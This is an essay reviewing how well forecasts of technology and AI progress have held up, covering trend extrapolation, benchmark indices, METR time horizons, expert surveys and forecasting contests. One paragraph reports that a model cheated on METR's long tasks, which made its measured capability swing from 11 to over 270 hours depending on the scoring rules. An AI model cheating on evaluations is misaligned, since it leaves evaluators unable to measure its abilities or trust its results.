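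They also disagree about what such a record is for. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. If someone gets nearly half of their surprising predictions right, we should take the next one seriously, even if they were wrong to sound certain. This seems right, since a forecast with a 40% chance of being true can be well worth preparing for, though nobody should build a factory that depends on it coming true.

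Karnofsky then argued that modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust than the Big Three's, since the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them, practised calibration and stated probabilities. Luu replied that a probability is no better than the knowledge behind it. One report that Karnofsky relied on put the chance of AI transforming the world by 2100 at between 34% and 88%, depending on how far the price of computing would fall. Luu thought the report's author, who wasn't a specialist in computer hardware, had more or less guessed the size of that fall. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay went further and expected such reports to do somewhat worse than the Big Three, because institutions try to look respectable. Neither side had graded forecasts of this newer kind to support its view. Practising calibration probably helps people avoid overconfidence like Kahn and Wiener's, but they can't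 learn from it how fast chips will improve.

### AI in twenty years

Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to grade because many of their dates still lie in the future. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala instead looked for patterns in 95 predictions, made since 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed also resembled those whose dates had not yet passed.

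Twenty years is a convenient range for a forecast because it is close enough for the forecaster's own work to matter and far enough away that nobody will check soon. Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, and found no support for it.

A date that stays twenty years away looks like proof that forecasters learn nothing, but a consistent forecaster can produce one. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Then:

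chance that AI has not arrived after n years = 0.966ⁿ

If a forecaster gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not yet arrived falls to one half after 20 years. If the next year passes without AI and the forecaster still thinks 3.4% is right, the halfway date moves a year later and is again 20 years off. But this forecaster must also give AI a one-in-four chance of arriving within about eight years and a one-in-four chance of taking more than forty. A point forecast of "twenty years" omits that range. It would also be strange for the yearly chance to stay the same for six decades while computers became millions of times faster.

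The collection was also probably not a fair sample of opinion, because people who think AI is two hundred years away, or who have no idea, rarely write articles about it. The pattern also can't show that the later predictions were wrong. A 2010 prediction that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away meant 2025 to 2035, which looks far more reasonable in 2026 than Simon's date of 1980 or Minsky's estimate of a single generation.

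Many predictions about AI can't be scored by date. Armstrong and Sotala put some of them in separate categories, such as plans, which say that a method would succeed if someone carried it out, and claims that AI is impossible without some new theory. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) instead examined the reasoning behind five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Kurzweil's book. This approach is sensible when there are no outcomes, but it depends on the examiner's judgment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasters of human-level AI lack resolved forecasts against which to check their calibration.

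### From decades to a few years

Most of these records cover forecasts made ten to fifty years ahead, so they don't transfer directly to a forecast for 2029. Kurzweil's scores suggest that accuracy improves as the horizon shortens. Armstrong's main group of volunteers judged 42% of his ten-year predictions right, and a later group judged about 24% of the twenty-year predictions from the same book right. The graders and the statements differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but Fye and colleagues also found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate in a broader collection.

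Shorter-range forecasts can also be unreliable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Technology may be easier to forecast because a forecaster can often ask whether an existing trend will continue, whereas a political revolution may depend on a chain of accidents.

In February 2018, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, published probability forecasts for 2023, including seven about AI. He graded them himself five years later. The first six AI forecasts were yes-or-no questions.

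| Forecast for 2023 | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can hail a self-driving car in at least one US city | 80% | Yes |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | No |
| Anyone can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | No |
| AI beats a top human player at the video game StarCraft | 70% | Yes |
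| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute still exists | 80% | Yes |

The probabilities add up to 3.0, so Alexander expected three of the six to happen, and three did. Each time, he gave the outcome that occurred more than a 50% chance. This is a very good result for a generalist, but six questions is a small sample, and four of them were about self-driving vehicles, so he could easily have been wrong on all four together. The seventh question was whether people would take the risks of AI more seriously, which he could only judge by impression.

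His science and technology section went worse. It had nineteen forecasts, mainly about genetics, drugs and spaceflight, and his probabilities implied that about 5.5 would come true. He counted only two that had. He seems to have missed a third, since NASA's new rocket sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew in November 2022, but three is still well below 5.5. He had given even odds to SpaceX flying people around the Moon and to American regulators approving MDMA for therapy, and neither happened by 2023.

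Kahn and Wiener's list showed the same division over 33 years, with computing ahead of medicine and transport. Two records can't establish a rule, and Alexander's StarCraft question was about a game, while his space and drug questions depended on rockets, clinical trials and official approval. Still, the shared pattern is some reason not to apply an average error rate for all technology to software.

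Probabilities also make forecasts easier to grade. If Kurzweil had given the eyeglass displays a 30% chance of being common by 2009, their absence would have counted only slightly against him, and nobody would have needed to argue about what he meant by "used". Alexander's worst miss was political. He gave a 1% chance that the Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its decision protecting abortion rights. The Court overturned it in 2022. He thought afterwards that he should have said 5% to 10%, a much smaller correction than admitting he had been flatly wrong.

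Alexander's seven questions about AI did not cover the development that mattered most, AI that could generate images and stories on request. He mentioned the possibility in the text above the questions, writing that if it happened, people would say the results were nothing like real art. Systems that did both were in wide use by early 2023. He was proud of having mentioned the possibility, since no good language model existed when he wrote, but he had given it no probability, so it did not count toward his score.

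## Trend extrapolation and how its error grows with time

Trend extrapolation forecasts a measured quantity by assuming it will keep changing at its past rate. It is much easier to test than a futurist's judgment because anyone can apply the same rule to old data thousands of times and check its errors. Researchers have done this for the costs of dozens of technologies. Simple extrapolation rules also tend to be about as accurate as human forecasters, so they are a sensible starting point even for someone who expects the trend to break.

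### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted ten more years of the same. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost now × e^(−μt)

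Here μ is the yearly rate of decline. At μ = 0.1, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

Wright's law is older and doesn't mention time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that aeroplanes got cheaper by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled:

cost = constant × (total number made so far)^(−w)

If Wright's law is right, a government can make solar panels cheaper by ordering more of them, whereas under Moore's law the price falls over time regardless of how many it orders.

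Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

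The two laws nearly tie because production tends to grow exponentially while costs fall exponentially, an explanation the economist Devendra Sahal had suggested earlier. If total production doubles every two years and the cost falls by 10% a year, then each doubling comes with a 19% fall in cost, and the same data fit both laws. Only a sharp change in production could separate them, and the data contained few such changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster gains little by checking one against the other. In the data of Nagy and colleagues, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

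### A formula for the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant drift plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage leaves the price 20% above the trend, the next year starts from that higher price. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the past m years and continues it from the latest value.

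Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive in each of the h years ahead, and if they are independent with standard deviation s, their variances add up to s²h. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. Its variance is s²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after h years it contributes h² times as much. Together:

error variance = s² × (h + h²/m)

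New shocks cause most of the error in a short forecast. Error in the estimated drift contributes just as much once the forecast extends as many years ahead as there are years of data.

Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, so its natural logarithm rises by an average of 0.35 a year, with s = 0.2 and ten years of data. The standard deviation of the forecast error three years ahead is 0.2 × √(3 + 0.9), or about 0.39. An error of that size is a factor of about 1.5 (e^0.39) in the quantity, or about 1.1 years of average growth (0.39 / 0.35).

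| Forecast horizon | Typical error as a factor | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 years | 4.7 | 4.5 |

A forecaster who extrapolates the trend ten years ahead expects the quantity to be 32 times as large as today, with roughly a two-in-three chance that it will be between 13 and 78 times as large.

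Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only five yearly changes to estimate each drift. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another, as did slow years. In the example, doubling the squared error raises the typical error from 1.1 to 1.6 years for a forecast three years ahead, and from 2.6 to 3.6 years for one ten years ahead.

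Even these figures probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. They judged improvement on the whole record, including the years that the forecasts covered, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies were about to stall.

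The size of the shocks also varies widely. The next table applies the formula to five of their estimates, again assuming ten years of data and independent shocks.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | s | Typical error at ten years, as a factor | In years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | 8% | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
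| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 41 | 4.4 |

A forecast of the cost of DNA sequencing can be wrong by a factor of 41 but only four years off, because the cost halves about every ten months. Solar costs fall more slowly, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two, the typical error, is nearly seven years off. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks on average, and Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect that. If the pattern extends to AI, which is improving faster than almost anything in their data, we should expect AI forecasts to be wrong by large factors even when their dates are fairly accurate.

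### Exponential growth bias

People who extrapolate by eye rather than by calculation tend to underestimate compound growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. The classic experiments are in Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one, participants saw a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and had to guess its value five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the correct answer was roughly 22,000. In experiments like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct one.

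In the 1975 experiments, participants underestimated exponential growth even when it was explained to them or they had everyday experience with things that grow. In 1978 Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported that showing people more data points didn't reduce the bias either. Later studies found it outside the laboratory. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think coronavirus cases were growing linearly. Warning people about the bias improved their estimates, so it is somewhat easier to correct than the 1975 results suggested.

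The bias can easily outweigh the random errors. Suppose a quantity has risen from 100 to 200 in two years. Someone who adds another 100 every two years expects 600 eight years later, but if the quantity keeps doubling, it reaches 3,200. That forecast is more than five times too low, whereas the mechanical forecast in the example is typically off by a factor of 2.4 even at ten years.

Professional forecasters can avoid this bias by plotting the data on a logarithmic scale, which turns steady compound growth into a straight line. The bias therefore probably explains the public's surprise better than it explains experts' errors. The analysts who expected 25 million American mobile subscribers by 1997 had the growth figures, but they seem to have doubted that such growth could last. Such doubt is sometimes justified.

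### Ceilings, changes of rate and bad measures

Growth that approaches a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens later. Forecasters can infer almost nothing about the ceiling from the early part of the curve. For example, three quantities that start at 1 and initially double about once a year grow almost identically at first, even if one has a ceiling of 100, another has a ceiling of 1,000, and the third has none.

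| | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 7.5 | 91 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 7.9 | 506 |
| No ceiling | 8.0 | 1,024 |

With yearly shocks of 20%, nobody could tell the three apart after three years, and by the tenth year they differ up to elevenfold.

In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and projected that it would meet 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, while an International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels producing 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and therefore a much smaller share of its energy. The extrapolation will miss by a wide margin, although the agency's scenario now looks too slow. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

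A trend can also change its rate without reaching a ceiling. In 1975 Moore revised his law, expecting the number of components on a chip to double every two years instead of every year. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes the same slowdown, with a period of 18-month doubling between the two rates. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. If a technology's rate of progress halves right after a forecast, the technology will be five years behind schedule after ten years, about twice the typical error in the example. The cost data include several such changes, so the measured errors already account for ordinary ones.

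Sometimes a trend continues but no longer predicts what the forecaster wants to know. Engineers kept fitting more transistors on each chip after the mid-2000s, but clock speeds, which had risen for decades, levelled off. Anyone who used transistor counts to predict how fast an ordinary program would run overestimated its speed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Nobody has a long record of the unit cost of intelligence, so people who extrapolate AI progress mostly use test scores. A single benchmark is a poor choice because scores can't go above 100%, and AI systems have often come close to that within a few years. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

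The best score was rising by about 6 points a year until OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year. Epoch fitted this line to models released up to June 2026 and extended it to the end of the year. For early November the line gave 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. That score was at the top of the range and six points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

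Three months earlier, in mid-August, the best score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. This was two points below the trend line, and an observer could have concluded too early that progress had slowed. Extending the line for older, non-reasoning models would have produced a much larger error. That line reaches only about 146 in November 2026 and doesn't reach 174 until about 2031.

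Two straight lines fitted after the fact are weak evidence that progress sped up, since a line with a bend fits almost any noisy series better than a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a fairer test. In April, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well they predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test. The main comparison was between forecasts six months ahead. For the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards.

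The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without any tools, and companies haven't trained their models much for that situation. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change. Epoch points out that the three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

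The size of the change depends on where one puts the break. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024 and found a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year, which is slightly less than double, compared with more than double for a rise from 6 to 14.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. No scale of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. If a point is easier to gain at 160 than at 130, the index could rise faster while ability improves at the same pace as before. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "acceleration". Forecasters can still predict the index itself, because a forecast of 168 can be compared with a score of 174 however much ability a point represents.

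An overall score also averages out differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists the OpenAI model at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. At 14 points a year, the difference between the two fields is about five months of progress. The *Epoch Brief* lists the same model at 169 overall, so some of Fable 5.2's six-point lead over the trend line may come from changes in how Epoch calculates the scores.

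### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success at each length. The system's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures how hard a task is, and that the AI usually finishes several times faster than the person. Because the people start each task without background knowledge of it, a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

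*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that rate, the best models would have reached nearly seven hours by November 2026. METR published an update on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a working week for models including GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The forecast based on the old rate was therefore about six times too low, or a year and a half late. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

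The acceleration also appears in earlier data. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's previous estimate for the years after 2023, a doubling every 129 days with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from tripling each year to growing tenfold each year. The post said the pace could slow in 2026 or 2027 if scaling up reinforcement learning proved inefficient, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

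The length of the time horizon is much less certain than its doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

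Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) warned that its June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. These estimates are more than four doublings apart, which is well over a year of progress even at the fast rate. METR also considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then, which is why the November update needed longer tasks.

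Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024. If anything, this strengthens the case for acceleration, because the time horizon doubled faster after doubling it had become harder.

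Neither series is a good measure of work that needs judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them have the highest scores on its index. An employer who relies on an accurate extrapolation of next year's index could therefore still hand over the wrong work.

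### A second acceleration

Some evidence suggests that progress sped up again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessment relied on.

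Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, about 13 points a year. It then rose 1.7 times as fast, at 22 points a year, to reach 162.5 by June 2026. Part of this speed-up was catching up, since Anthropic was about three points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and ahead by June. The best score from any company was still close to the trend of 14 points a year in June. The jump to 174 in November is consistent with either a second acceleration or an ordinary lucky end to the year, and one model isn't enough evidence to tell which.

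If AI is speeding up AI research, neither the old rate of progress nor the new one will last, because each better model makes the next one arrive sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Epoch AI's April test included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Two straight lines fit better overall, but several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out compounding acceleration.

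Extrapolating an acceleration is much riskier than extrapolating a rate. The forecast error caused by a wrong rate grows in proportion to the horizon, while the error caused by a wrong acceleration grows with the square of the horizon, and the estimate of acceleration here rests on about one year of data from one company. If Epoch's index rose at 1.3 to 3 times its present 14 points a year, without compounding, it would stand between 192 and 216 in November 2027. At its present rate, it would reach 216 in November 2029.

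### Continuing the old rate or the new one

The table starts from a score of 174 and a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Rate continued | November 2027 | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 6 points a year | 180 | 192 |
| Index, 14 points a year | 188 | 216 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 130 hours (3 weeks) | 1,400 hours (8 months) |
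| Time horizon, doubling every 129 days | 280 hours (7 weeks) | 14,000 hours (7 years) |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 400 hours (10 weeks) | 41,000 hours (20 years) |

After three years, the fastest and slowest forecasts of the time horizon differ by a factor of 29. Random shocks in the earlier example gave a typical error of only a factor of 1.5 over the same period, so most of the uncertainty is about which rate to use. The disagreement is smaller but still serious when measured in years. At the old rate, the time horizon would take almost six years to reach the level it reaches in three at the new rate, and the index would take seven.

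A forecaster who believes that the rate changed in 2024 also cannot use the older data to estimate the new rate. Farmer and Lafond got their best forecasts by using as many years as they could, up to 16, but the costs they studied had mostly changed at a single rate. Reasoning models have existed for about two years, so m = 2. The formula then gives a squared error at three years nearly twice as large as with ten years of data, and more than half of that error comes from not knowing the drift.

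The fast forecast for 2029 may also be impossible to check. METR counts something as a long task only if people couldn't split it into independent pieces, and nobody can time a professional on a 20-year task to grade an AI system. The 2027 forecasts of 130 hours and 400 hours are easier to tell apart because they differ by about a factor of three. An error in the human times would shift the 2026 and 2027 horizons together, so it would barely change the growth between them. A dispute over how to score cheating, like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol, could still make it unclear which forecast was right.

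## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021 and what happened

Researchers can test an extrapolation rule on old data, but testing human forecasters takes longer because they have to make their predictions before the results are known. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of how well AI systems would do on particular benchmarks by particular dates, and enough of those dates have passed to grade the forecasts. The early forecasts were mostly far too low, while some of the later ones were surprisingly close.

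### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in videos and pictures that have been altered to cause errors. About 60 to 70 people made forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

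| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected scores on MATH of 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, but the score reached 50.3% ten months after they made the forecast, nearly three years early.

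One model caused almost the whole gap on MATH. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. It raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, but the forecast of 21% for the following year would still have been much too low.

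The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's website also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. A score of 50.3% was higher than about three-quarters of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026. Steinhardt himself had been surprised that the Hypermind crowd expected as much as 52% by 2025.

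In 2021 hardly anyone had tried language models on MATH, so forecasters had no real trend to extrapolate and a reason to forecast a wide range of scores. A jump of this size also had a precedent. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, graded the forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. This time he had registered his own forecasts, in July 2022. He had put the chance of a lower score at 41% for MATH and 66% for MMLU, so both results were well within the range he expected. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again put almost no probability on the MMLU result, although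 they had an extra month and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning.

Steinhardt had published that reasoning, so he could also check whether he was right for the right reasons. He had listed possible improvements on MATH and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The best score rose by 18. His rough breakdown afterwards was:

18 = 5 (bigger model) + 4 (better balance of size and data) + 2 (more data) + 8 (training on its own correct solutions) − 1 (less mathematical text)

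He had expected most of these, but he forgot that bigger models usually get more training data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respect. He was also somewhat lucky with the rules. The paper that set the record described another technique that added about 10 points, but it didn't count because the researchers had trained on problems the rules didn't allow. Under a looser rule, his forecast would have looked too cautious.

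The tendency to underestimate AI progress may be specific to benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and there was no sign of bias across all the questions. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures reflect AI progress well, since the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations. Still, the result is a good reason not to conclude that people underestimate AI in general because they underestimated test scores. The Metaculus forecasts did only a little better than spreading probability evenly over every possible answer, even though the tournament offered prize money.

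### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, sought forecasts from people who had published at the main machine learning conferences, rather than from the forecasting enthusiasts that forecasting platforms attract. She and her colleagues surveyed 352 of these researchers in 2016. They asked almost exactly the same questions between June and August 2022 for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

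In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded both surveys on 32 milestones, using judges to decide which ones AI had reached by about 2023. For each milestone, the table shows the date by which the median respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of success.

| Milestone | Reached | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
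| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best players of the game Angry Birds | Not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |

The researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 respondents were too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached, including some it had reached before the survey. The poker question might have been misleading, since respondents could assume that nobody would ask about something a program had done in 2019. But ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to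 ten years.

Alexander suspects that neither group was really forecasting. He thinks people answer "about six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless, and would say the same in any year. That answer happened to be right in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022. For the typical milestone, the expected date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. This is halfway between no change, which would mean people had a fixed date in mind, and a six-year shift, which would mean they always gave the same distance.

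This explanation fits the dates well, but it can't show that individual researchers got worse, because only 45 of the 740 people in the second survey had answered the first. It also doesn't explain why the 2022 respondents were so poor at judging which tasks were easiest. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). The 2016 respondents' errors had more of a pattern. Levermore (2023) found that AI had progressed faster than they predicted in writing and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

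In the autumn of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the survey grew to 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's date of 2060. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

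Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. One might expect the task forecasts to change more, because machines can't do everything until they can do each task.

The wording of the question affected the answers more than the events of 2023 did. Half of the respondents named the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and they put it 17 years away. The others gave their chance for particular years, which implied 34 years. Respondents who were asked when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, gave an average date of 2116. This evidence is too weak to justify planning around 2047. But the wording was the same in both years, so the thirteen-year move probably reflects a change of mind. The survey also included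 four more conferences in 2023, but Grace and colleagues checked that this hadn't noticeably changed the answers. The survey records what researchers believed, and it will be decades before their forecasts can be graded.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, including those on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages.

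| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results are less bad for the superforecasters than they look, because all four depend on the progress of language models. They're closer to one surprise with a chance of about one in ten than to four separate ones. Even so, Minerva's result was, in effect, a warning. Steinhardt reports that at the first stage of the tournament the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that scores on MATH would pass 55% by 2024, and he thinks they had missed the new result. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future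 progress", but as a group they still underestimated it.

The experts gave about two and a half times as much probability to the AI outcomes as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions. Their forecasts about green technology may explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, and the experts were further off. Experts seem to expect fast progress in their own field whether or not it is coming. If so, their better result on AI is weaker evidence of their knowledge than it appears.

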